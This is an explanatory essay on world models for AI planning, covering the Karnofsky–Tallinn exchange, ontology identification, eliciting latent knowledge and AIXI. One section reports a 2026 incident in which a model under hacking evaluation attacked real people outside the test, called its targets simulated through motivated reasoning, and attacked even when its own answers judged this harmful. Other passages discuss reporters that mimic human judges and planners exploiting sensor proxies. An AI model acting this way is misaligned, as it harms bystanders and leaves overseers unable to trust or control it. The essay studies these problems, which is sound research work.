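# World models for choosing actions: is representing reality and human wants the hard part of building AI?

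## Choosing an action by computation, and the claim that the model is the hard part

A world model is anything computable that predicts how the world will change, in particular after a given action. The rules of chess, written as a program that turns a position and a move into the next position, are a world model of the game. So is a set of weather equations, or a neural network that has learned from video to predict where a cup will end up when a robot arm pushes it. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry working models of their surroundings and try out actions on them before acting. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces present research back to that proposal, and finds no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. The definition used here is broad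 enough to leave those questions open.

A computer can use a world model to choose what to do if it also has a measure of how good each outcome is and a way to search for the action that leads to the best one. One long-standing view is that the world model is the hard part, because somebody has to put both reality and what people want into a form a computer can use.

### From prediction to choice

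The standard vocabulary comes from the study of sequential decisions. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough to predict from. An *action* is something the system can do in that state. The *transition model* is the formal version of a world model: for a state *s* and an action *a*, it gives the probability of each possible next state *s′*. The *objective*, which other writers call a utility or reward function, gives each outcome a number, higher for better. The *planner* is the search procedure that tries out candidate actions in the world model and returns the one with the best predicted score. With *P* for the transition model and *U* for the objective, the rule is

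$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, U(s')$$

For each action, the agent multiplies the score of every possible next state by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total.

Most decisions come in sequences, and each choice affects which choices are open later. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) therefore defines the best choice in terms of a whole *policy*, a rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does next. The best policy has the highest expected sum of scores over all the steps. To estimate that sum, a planner repeatedly feeds the model's predictions back into the model, and each predicted sequence of states is a *rollout*. Often the agent cannot see the state directly, as when a robot does not know what is behind a door. It then has to keep a probability for every state it might be in and revise those probabilities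 with each new observation.

Suppose a driver can choose route A, which takes 20 minutes if a bridge is open and 80 if it is closed, or route B, which always takes 35. The objective is to arrive as soon as possible on average. If the transition model gives the bridge a 0.9 chance of being open, the expected time for A is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26 minutes, so the planner chooses A, which should save 9 minutes. But if the true chance is 0.5, A takes 50 minutes on average, 15 more than B. The error came from the model, since the objective matched what the driver wanted and the search compared both routes correctly.

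An error in a model does damage only if it changes the choice, though, and the damage depends on how much worse the new choice is. The two routes tie when the chance of an open bridge is 0.75. A model that puts the chance at 0.76 when it is really 0.99 is far off, but the planner still returns the right route. If the true chance is 0.74, the same model leads to the wrong route, which takes 36 seconds longer on average. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) makes the same point about learned models, which can predict observations accurately and still miss what matters for choosing an action.

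The example also shows why it helps to keep the predictions, the objective and the search separate. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes the world model as descriptive and the planner as normative, and warns that combining them hides whether a failure came from wrong predictions, a wrong objective or a poor search. When the parts are separate, someone can correct the 0.9 without changing the rest, or correct the objective if the model is already accurate.

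### Kinds of model, and doing without one

The driver could also choose a route without a model. Someone who has never heard of the bridge can drive each route twenty times, record the times and choose the route with the lower average. This is *model-free* choice, which means learning from experience which actions work well, without using a world model. Choice that uses one is *model-based*. The survey *World Models* (2026) gives DQN, PPO and SAC, three widely used learning algorithms, as typical model-free methods because the trained system goes straight from input to action without searching through possible futures.

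The two approaches respond differently when the roads or the driver's goal change. If the bridge shuts for a month, the model-based driver changes one number, while the model-free driver has to keep running into the closure until the average time for A rises above 35 minutes. Now suppose the driver has a train to catch in 40 minutes and cares only about catching it. The bridge is open nine times in ten, so A succeeds with probability 0.9 and B with certainty. The better choice switches from A to B, although the roads haven't changed. The driver can work this out with the same transition model, but not from a record of average times. The survey lists this reuse among the advantages of a learned world model. It also notes a danger called model exploitation, in which a policy trained on long rollouts of an inaccurate model may come to exploit the model's errors.

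*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) mainly divides world models into explicit and implicit ones. An *explicit* world model is a separate part of the system that can run on its own and answer direct queries about what would follow an action. An *implicit* one consists of predictive structure inside a network's representations or policy, with no standalone function to call. Large language models are the usual example of the implicit kind. Their basic training is predicting the next piece of text, but the text is full of events, actions and consequences, and Zhu argues that such training may give the models knowledge of the world. He adds that producing plausible sequences does not guarantee accurate predictions about unfamiliar interventions.

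They also differ in how they are made. A *simulator* is a program, usually written by people, that computes how an environment changes step by step. A learned model gets its predictions from data. According to *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026), hand-written simulators are transparent and can be executed but take a lot of work to design and adapt, while learned neural models are more flexible but less consistent over many steps. The paper calls these two kinds "explicit" and "implicit", but a learned model can also be explicit in the sense used here. For example, GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting, predicts hundreds of atmospheric variables and uses its own output as input to forecast further ahead. It has no planner attached, and the Shanghai team classes it as a simulator rather than an agent because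 it selects no actions.

### Karnofsky's program

An unusually concrete version of the claim that the model is the hard part appears in a phone call and a series of emails from May and June 2011, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) agreed to publish. Holden Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and a founder of Skype, supported the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the dangers of AI more capable than people. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, took part in the opening call. They were discussing whether the institute's work was useful.

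Karnofsky doubted it, partly because he expected advanced AI to resemble Google Maps, working out a good plan and displaying it but leaving the user to act on it. On 18 May he expressed this idea as a short program whose steps match the parts defined above almost one for one.

1. `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` takes the user's request and builds an objective from it. Karnofsky described this as a function of merely human quality for understanding what a speaker wants.
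2. `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions` starts a loop over a fixed list of candidate actions.
3. `prediction_function($action,$data)` is the world model. It takes one action and a fixed body of data, larger than any person could digest, and returns the predicted outcome.
4. `utility_function($action_outcome)` scores that outcome.
5. An `if` statement compares the score with the best so far and, when the new one is higher, keeps the new action as the leader. Together with the loop, this is the planner.
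6. `report($leading_action)` shows the winning action to the user, broken into steps, with predictions for different times and assumptions.

The program does not carry out the action. Karnofsky then said that, of these functions, only `prediction_function` would have to do anything beyond what people and computers could already do. He asked Tallinn which function was the worrying one.

He made the statement as a step in an argument about safety, not as an estimate of the work involved in each line. People could already interpret one another's requests in 2011, so by Karnofsky's test that function needed nothing new, but it does not follow that anyone knew how to program it. The claim looks much stronger if a reader takes "no better than a person" to mean "easy to write".

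The program also has a gap, because its third line returns one outcome per action instead of a probability for each possible outcome. Suppose the bridge is open with probability 0.6 and the function returns the most likely outcome. The program then scores A at 20 minutes and B at 35, and reports A, although A takes 44 minutes on average. To fix this, the function can return the whole distribution and the program can average over it, as the formula does. But this makes the function's job larger, since it must get the probabilities right as well as the most likely outcome.

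Karnofsky expected the function to come from researchers working out how the human brain turns data into predictions and then running the same procedure on better hardware. He thought a machine was unlikely to learn general intelligence by trial and error. A program can improve at chess this way because the rules are fully known, so it can play against a simulation. For the real world, he wrote on 15 May, one would seem to need a perfect simulation of everything, which he considered infeasible.

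### Tallinn's objection

Tallinn answered on 25 May that `prediction_function` was exactly what concerned him. Over the following weeks he gave several reasons, not all about the same issue.

Tallinn argued that the program will predict badly wherever the outcome depends on questions it cannot answer. A function that predicts the result of any action has to be competent in every subject the action might touch, including other people. On 13 June he remarked that predicting a world full of intelligent agents did not seem simpler to him than programming. Karnofsky agreed that such prediction is difficult but rejected Tallinn's conclusion. He replied that people cannot predict an individual insect with much precision either, despite being far cleverer than insects. A predictor could be poor at foreseeing individual human actions and still design medicines or weapons.

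In his best-known remark, on 22 June, he wrote that because the two had defined the program as a full general intelligence, the predict function was in effect "a rug" under which all potential issues were swept. He worried that computing an answer might have side effects in the world, such as the program taking over more computing resources. Karnofsky replied the same day that he saw only a calculation, in which the action and data go in as numbers and a formula produces a prediction. He added that people can also consider an action without performing it.

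The exchange about side effects ended in a difference of intuition, but the remark applies more widely, and readers soon took it that way. Karnofsky restated his proposal in public in May 2012, this time as a contrast between a "tool", which calculates the best action and then explains it, and an "agent", which calculates the best action and then executes it. The relevant part of that text was reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, where one commenter objected that `prediction_function` made it too easy to hide details. The commenter asked whether the function should predict what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the program recommends it. These can differ. If a navigation service sends every driver over the same bridge, it will cause a queue there, and a forecast that ignores the service's own advice will miss it.

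Naming a function does not reduce the work of building it, so it is fair to object that the program sweeps the difficulty under the rug. But this objection does not count against Karnofsky's claim that the model is the hard part. If every difficulty really is inside `prediction_function`, he was right about where the difficulty lies. Refuting him would require finding serious difficulties elsewhere in the program.

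### Four unexplained parts, and a puzzle with exact rules

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, attempted this in 2012. He counted four components that Karnofsky had named without explaining how they work: one for understanding what the user wants, a world model, a planner, and a function that explains the result to the user.

Explaining a plan is harder than the single word `report` suggests. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move, the full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence as the basis of a cancer drug, its user may have no way to check that the resulting protein folds as predicted. Yudkowsky argued that adding "the plan must be understandable" to the objective creates a new problem, because the search may then favour plans for the impression their explanations make.

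His case for the planner rests on Rubik's Cube, where the world model is a short program that computes the result of any sequence of turns quickly and without error. Karnofsky's loop over all possible actions is still impractical. There are 18 possible turns at each step, so there are about 10²⁵ sequences of twenty turns, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need some 400 million years. Practical planners check only a tiny fraction of the candidates and need a good way to choose which ones. Yudkowsky added that the plan they find will then depend on the search method as well as the objective.

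The history of the puzzle supports his claim. Rokicki, Kociemba, Davidson and colleagues report in *God's Number is 20* that it took fifteen years from the Cube's introduction to find a position that provably needs twenty turns, and fifteen more to prove that no position needs more. They finished the proof in July 2010, using mathematical shortcuts and about 35 years of computer time. Even so, they did not find the shortest solution for each of the 43 quintillion positions. At the solving rates they give, doing that by the same method would have taken about 500 times as long.

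Yudkowsky went a little too far, however, when he wrote that nobody could yet compute the minimum solution for all Cubes. That is true of the complete set, but the same team reports that a good desktop computer found shortest solutions for individual scrambled Cubes at 0.36 per second, or about one every three seconds. It found solutions of twenty turns or fewer at 3,900 per second. Finding a shortest solution took about ten thousand times as long as finding a good one, but both were practical on the ordinary Cube.

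The same split is sharper for larger Cubes. Demaine, Eisenstat and Rudoy (2017), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Optimally is NP-complete*, proved that finding shortest solutions for a Cube with *n* layers per side belongs to a class of problems with no known method whose running time stays manageable as *n* grows. *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) notes that the classical methods that solve the ordinary Cube optimally do not extend even to four layers. Good solutions are easier to find. *Solving Large Rubik's Cubes within a Factor of 2.37+o(1) of Optimal* (Mrzyglocki, Rokicki and colleagues, 2026) gives a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the Cube's surface area. For very large Cubes, its solutions to almost all scrambles are guaranteed to be at most about 2.37 times as long as the shortest possible ones. Learning also helps. The solver in *A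 Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (2025) found a shortest solution for 98.4 per cent of a standard set of scrambles of the ordinary Cube and also solved Cubes with four and five layers.

When the model is exact, the computation needed to find the best action varies greatly from problem to problem. Zhu describes a classical case from control engineering in which the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, and the penalties are quadratic. The best action is then a matrix multiplied by the state, so hardly any search is needed. Murphy considers a known world whose state the agent cannot fully see, where a best policy exists in principle but computing it is "wildly intractable".

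So the Cube refutes the strongest form of the claim, that a perfect model would leave nothing difficult to do. It is weaker evidence that search is the main obstacle in practice. People rarely need the provably best plan, and they had the Cube's exact rules throughout the long search for good methods. Nobody has such rules for a hospital or an economy, so more search there only examines more of the model's uncertain predictions.

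### Two claims in one

The phrase "the model is the hard part" covers two claims, either of which could be true without the other, and they correspond to different lines of the 2011 program. The first is that the hard part is representing how the world works well enough to predict what an action would lead to (`prediction_function`). The second is that the hard part is representing which outcomes people would prefer (`construct_utility_function`). Karnofsky's statement supports only the first claim and implies that modeling human wants requires nothing new. The broader view is that reality and human wants are both hard to put into a form a computer can use.

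For the model of reality, the cleanest evidence comes from changing only the model. *Agentic World Modeling* notes that an experimenter can run the same planner with different models of the dynamics. If performance jumps when an exact simulator replaces a learned model, the model was the bottleneck; if it hardly changes, the problem is in the search or the objective. Mathematics can settle narrower questions, such as whether a sufficiently capable agent must contain a world model and how much a given error in the model can hurt performance, but only under the assumptions of each theorem. The histories of projects that wrote knowledge down by hand show how much work it took and where it stopped. Tests of trained networks can show whether they learned that knowledge without anyone writing it down. If they did, that would change what "hard" means, because knowledge can be very hard to write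 down but fairly easy to learn.

Testing a model of human wants requires evidence from people. Researchers can train the model on some judgements and check it against others, ask the same people twice to see whether their answers change, or compare the answers of different groups. The line in Karnofsky's program returns a single objective. If people's judgements change with the wording of a question, or conflict in ways that no weighting resolves, part of the difficulty is deciding what the function should return, and better prediction alone will not solve that. Evidence from systems in use bears on both claims but is harder to interpret, because a bad result does not by itself show which part failed. The driver stuck at the closed bridge knows only that the trip took 80 minutes, which could also happen with a perfect model.

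## Why modelling the world is not the same as specifying values

Suppose the driver from the bridge example lets a navigation service choose the route and keeps arriving late. At least four faults could cause this, and a better forecast of the bridge would fix only one of them.

The service may predict wrongly. For example, it may pick route A because it overestimates the probability that the bridge is open. Correcting that one probability in the transition model fixes the error.

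The service can also have the wrong objective even when its prediction is right. Suppose it minimises average travel time and picks route A, but the driver has a train to catch, which the service has no information about, and needs the dependable route B. More data about the bridge can't help, because the service already has the right probability.

A less familiar fault occurs when the designers choose the right objective but connect it to the wrong part of the model. Suppose the driver wants the quickest trip and the designers want to provide it. Their model, learned from phone data, predicts both how long a drive takes and how long the phone records it as taking. The two figures nearly always agree, but on a third route, C, the phone loses its signal in a tunnel and logs the 50-minute drive as finished after 15 minutes. The model predicts both figures correctly. If the designers have connected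 "travel time" to the recorded figure, the planner chooses C.

Finally, a service may contain correct information about what the driver wants and not use it. For example, a service built on a language model might answer B when the driver asks which route suits somebody with a train in 40 minutes. But if its training rewarded low average times, it might still give A when the same driver asks for directions. To the driver, this looks just like the case of the wrong objective, but the repair is different. The designers have to make the choice of route depend on what the driver wants, but they don't have to find out what that is.

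### An objective can only use what the model contains

In the formula for choosing an action, the objective *U(s′)* scores the next state *s′* that the transition model predicts. If the model describes a state by arrival time alone, no objective can penalise a toll or favour a road that avoids a school. However clearly the driver explains these preferences, someone must first add tolls and schools to the model.

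In a hand-written model this is easy, because the programmer chose the variables and knows what each one means. A learned model may describe the next state by several hundred numbers without labels, and information about travel time may be spread over many of them. *Ontology identification* is the task of finding which parts of a learned world model correspond to the things people care about. (An *ontology*, in this usage, is the set of states and things in terms of which a model describes the world.)

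Even after someone has matched a goal to a world model, a change in the model can break the match. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent that uses classical physics and aims to keep a region at a fixed temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model. Its predictions improve, but the new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, in which case the agent can no longer evaluate its goal. The programmers could instead define the goal in terms of the agent's raw sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because builders care about effects in the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. Route C is a small example of the same problem.

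His alternative was to translate the goal. Let *φ(r | s)* be the degree to which a state *s* of the new model corresponds to a state *r* of the old one. The new objective is then

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{r} \phi(r \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(r)$$

To find *φ*, de Blanc also defined a map in the opposite direction and had a program search for the pair of maps that best lets each model stand in for the other. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect directly. The two models should also give matching predictions of what the sensors will show.

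De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal still gave the rightmost square a score of 1 and the rest 0.

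That goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. If it had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same translation would give a full score to the fourth of the five squares and about half a score to the middle one. These scores are definite, but nothing in the original goal shows that they are right. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large models.

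### People's values refer to their own picture of the world

De Blanc's agent starts with a goal written in a model its programmers understand, but with people, the original model is in somebody's head. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argued that what people value is a function of *latent variables*, which are quantities they infer rather than observe. The eyes receive only light, and the brain uses it to infer trees, cars or a friend's happiness. Yet people want the friend to be happy, not just look happy, and they want the same for strangers they will never meet. The *pointers problem* is to find what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to those variables.

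A person may care about something that doesn't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts. An AI that plans with that person's world model inherits its mistakes, but a more accurate model may have no variable that corresponds to what the person cares about.

Asking people what they value doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth imagined an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and has them rank the worlds. They put worlds with visible mass graves at the bottom, but they can't penalise a massacre that no picture shows, so the AI may learn that they object only to visible massacres. It could have them rank its possible actions instead, but then they have to predict the consequences, perhaps of technologies they have never heard of. Watching what people do doesn't solve the problem either, because their choices give no evidence of how much they value things those choices cannot affect.

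Wentworth concluded that the conceptual difficulty lies more in the pointers than in the values. That seems right for the massacre example. The ghost example is different, because a better model won't contain any ghosts, so somebody has to decide what the person would want on learning the truth. To keep the argument simple, Wentworth also assumed that the person is an ideal reasoner with one fixed objective. Whether real people have such an objective is a separate question.

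*Magical Categories* recounts a dispute that turned on a similar confusion. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed giving a powerful AI built-in recognition of human faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that it might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard replied that such a machine would recognise expressions better than people do, so a tiny picture would not fool it. That is a good answer to a charge of poor recognition, but a machine can distinguish a person from a picture and still have an objective that rewards both.

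### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the problem in terms of training neural networks. It supposes that one network learns to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and that a planner then searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. In the main example, retold in *Core assumptions of ELK*, the system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Some of its plans are too complicated for people to tell whether they would keep the diamond safe, tamper with a camera or let somebody swap in a fake. The predictor may well contain the information that separates these cases, since it has to model what happens in the vault to predict the video.

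One could therefore train a second network, a *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer whether the diamond is still there. The result might be what ARC calls a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor represents internally, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a human judge would infer from the limited evidence (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026).

| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
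|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief leaves a perfect copy | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Trainers can't tell the reporters apart from the first two rows. In the third row, people who label the example from the video will write "yes", so training on it favours the simulator. If the trainers leave out every case in which the video might have misled them, they lose the cases that would have shown which reporter they have. *Reward models*, which learn to predict people's ratings, have the same ambiguity.

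Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) made the distinction precise in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's decisions and the variables around it affect one another. In their account, an honest agent accurately reports its beliefs about the world. They also describe a natural but undesirable way for an agent to generalise from its training, which is to give the answers that people would evaluate as true.

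Researchers have recovered the right information from models in small, constructed cases. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes and repeats an experiment by Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose, who trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Using only questions without Bob, they then fitted a *probe*, a simple formula that reads an answer off a network's internal activity. The probe still recovered the correct answers on questions with Bob, which shows that the right answer can be readable inside a model even when its output is wrong. But the experimenters had planted the errors and could check every answer, which the owner of the vault cannot do. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under judges of varying quality, telling it which judge's standard applies, and then, in use, asking it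 to answer as if for an ideal judge. No ideal judge takes part in the training, so this approach also depends on how the model generalises.

### The reply that good models share concepts

If accurate models of the same world tend to converge on the same concepts, a good learned model should contain the variables people care about, and finding them may be fairly easy. For example, trees exist, and a model that groups them together predicts better than one that doesn't. Wentworth himself expected that even an alien with a radically different world model could recognise the pattern.

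The best-known version of the idea for neural networks is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it, increasingly capable models converge toward a shared statistical representation of the world, even when they differ in design, training data or whether they handle text or images. A typical test gives two networks the same items and compares which items each network places closest together. The overlap is greater for more capable networks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to.

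Other researchers dispute how deep the agreement goes. Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected the scores for the similarity that large networks would show by chance (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also reports their results). Agreement about which items are close neighbours still grew with network size, but the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may have removed that growth, so it remains unclear whether overall similarity increases with size. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found much more agreement in how they process input than in how they reason from it. On one common measure of similarity, networks with random, untrained weights scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so a good part of the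 similarity must come from shared design.

Even the more favourable results don't establish enough to specify an objective. Any model will place a real diamond and a perfect copy close together, so two networks can agree fully on which things are neighbours and still differ on the distinction the owner cares about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that similar internal structure doesn't settle what a representation is about. Most of this work also concerns text and images, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the extension to models that predict the effects of actions as largely unexplored.

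Even if the convergence were perfect, another doubt would remain. A good model of a vault with people watching it has one variable for the diamond inside and another for what the watchers believe about the diamond. Both are natural concepts, and a better model makes both easier to find. Convergence gives some reason to hope that the right variable exists, but the objective still has to be connected to the variable for the diamond and not the one for the watchers' beliefs.

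### Judging values and pursuing them

By 2023 anyone could put questions to a system that seemed to have learned a lot about what people want. In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, should change minds at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Barnett separated three things an AI might do: understand human values internally, provide an explicit function that people can use to score outcomes, and care about the result. The second requires more than the first, since an AI that understands human values might still lie about them or stay silent.

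On Barnett's reading, MIRI's researchers had expected the second to be hard, not only the third. He cited a 2016 paper in which Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares had also called the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia* a fairly realistic picture of AI. The broom is ordered to fill a cauldron and floods the room, because the order leaves out everything else Mickey Mouse cares about. But GPT-4 generally did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. From this, Barnett inferred that people could soon query such a model as a value function about as good as ordinary human judgement.

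Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He wrote that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictive model, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. Barnett answered that he had never said otherwise. His claim was about the explicit function, while Yudkowsky's reply was mostly about getting an AI to care. Another participant reduced Barnett's point to one line of code that calls GPT and asks what is good. A critic objected that a program can just as easily dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers, which nobody would call progress. As others pointed out, the comparison is not quite fair because a language model, unlike a stranger on the telephone, can be built into the system and given the full context of each decision.

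Barnett seems right on the narrow point. A navigation service can now work out from an ordinary sentence that the driver has a train to catch, which makes the wrong-objective fault much easier to avoid. Karnofsky's `construct_utility_function` no longer looks like an empty name. But GPT-4 scored descriptions of outcomes, and somebody has to supply a true description. In the vault example, GPT-4 would approve of "the diamond is on its stand" whichever reporter wrote it. Good judgement on ordinary cases also doesn't show whether the function stays reliable when a planner searches for outcomes that score well. The same kind of search turns errors in a world model into model exploitation.

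The remaining question is whether a model has human preferences or only predicts them. One commenter thought Yudkowsky's side had assumed the answer without arguing for it. One way to look for evidence that a model only predicts these preferences is to compare its answers with its actions.

### A model whose answers and actions disagreed

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model attacked people unconnected with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 had described its human targets as simulated. This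 looks like simply an error of prediction, and if it was, better information should have prevented the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using replays in a simulated environment. They took the progress summary that the model was working from just before the attack and added facts suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue its task in some replays and asked it directly about the target and the limits of the test in others.

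After about four added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but even with sixteen added facts it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models they tested, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where their answers called the attack harmful to real people. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

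This comes closest to demonstrating the fourth fault, because the same model could judge the same situation correctly, but that judgement did not control what it did. Judgement and action were not wholly disconnected, since an explicit prohibition stopped 22 of the 25 attacks, while supplying many relevant facts had stopped none. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) suggests that the gap also occurs outside hacking. It gave four models matching items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, and the same model showed strikingly different value priorities in the two forms.

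The AISI results also suggest that a model's goal can affect its predictions. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the target was real. Every one they observed favoured the conclusion that it was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that favours finishing the task, though their evidence for that cause is indirect. If they are right, the model's goal partly caused the wrong prediction, and more facts about the target would not reliably correct it. The replays all concerned hacking exercises, and the one model that never attacked may have suspected that its conduct was being tested.

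### Whether solving one problem would solve the other

A perfect world model would not solve the problem of values. It would predict what people want, but its designers would still have to pick out that prediction from the many others in the model, such as what people will say they want, and then make the planner act on it. The AISI replays suggest that the last step can fail even when asking one question would provide the information.

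The reverse fails more simply. An objective that captured exactly what the driver wants would say nothing about whether the bridge is open.

The two problems partly depend on each other. An objective can't refer to a distinction that the world model lacks, so progress on specifying values often requires a better model first. Working out what people want also involves modelling them. In turn, the objective determines which predictions matter. For the driver who wants the shortest average trip, the service must estimate whether the chance of an open bridge is above 0.75. For the driver with a train in 40 minutes, B is always at least as good as A, so the service doesn't need to forecast whether the bridge will be open.

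## Theorems on whether a capable agent must have a world model

If simple rules like "always take route B" could cover everything an agent does, its builders could leave out the world model, so the model could hardly be the hard part of building AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took roughly this view in 1991, when he proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly. Theorems can test this view, at least for agents and environments simple enough to define exactly.

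### AIXI, an agent with every computable model

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, at the opposite extreme from Brooks's proposal, is a mathematical definition of an agent that has, in effect, every computable world model at once. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) combined decision theory, which picks the best action for an agent that knows the true probabilities, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts a sequence from an unknown source.

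At each step *k* the agent outputs an action *a*, and the environment returns an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is a number. AIXI treats the environment as an unknown computer program *q* that turns actions into observations and rewards. It keeps every program that would have produced exactly what it has seen so far. A program of *ℓ(q)* bits gets a weight of 2 to the power −*ℓ(q)*, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then takes the action with the highest weighted total of future reward, up to some final step *m*. Hutter's retrospective, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), notes that the rule fits into a single line:

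$$a_k^* = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last sum adds the weights of all programs that fit one possible history. The bracket contains the reward still to come in that history. In the alternating sums and maxima, the sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima choose the best response at each later step.

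Suppose the bridge has been open for twenty days. "Always open" might take 50 bits to write as a program, and "open for twenty days, then closed for good" might take 60. Both fit the evidence, but AIXI gives the shorter one 1,024 times the weight, so it expects the bridge to stay open without ruling out that it will close.

AIXI needs no hand-written world model and assumes only that the environment is computable. It also learns efficiently. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that Solomonoff's method, which AIXI uses to predict, makes the fewest prediction mistakes on average over all computable environments. The paper also calls AIXI the upper bound on a measure of intelligence, but that measure favours simple environments in the same way AIXI does, so AIXI scores highest by definition.

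Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, remarked that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because even defining the driving problem properly is a challenge. He proposed AIXI as a definition of the whole AI problem. AIXI leaves out what people want, because it receives the reward as an input and somebody has to decide when to send it.

No computer can run AIXI, because it must consider infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing the next output, and no general test can identify those. The 2012 retrospective still described AIXI as computable in the limit, meaning that some procedure could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that by default AIXI is not computable even in the limit. They also found a version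 that is computable in the limit and comes within a chosen margin of the best expected reward, but such a procedure need not reveal when its guesses have settled.

Hutter also defined a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which he describes as more intelligent than any other agent limited to programs of length *l* and computation time *t*. Its own computation time is of the order *t* · 2*ˡ*. If programs are limited to 100 bits, or about twelve characters of text, there are about 10³⁰ of them. Even if each took only a billionth of a second, the computation would last some 40 trillion years. AIXI doesn't need anyone to write its model, but it has to find one through a search that is impossible to carry out.

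### What the good regulator theorem proves

AIXI contains world models because Hutter built them in, but other agents might succeed without them. The title of a famous 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby seems to rule that out: "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

The theorem itself is much weaker, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models*. It concerns a regulator that tries to minimise the entropy of outcomes, making them as predictable as possible. Under several strong assumptions, such a regulator must follow a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpreted that mapping from states to actions as a model of the system.

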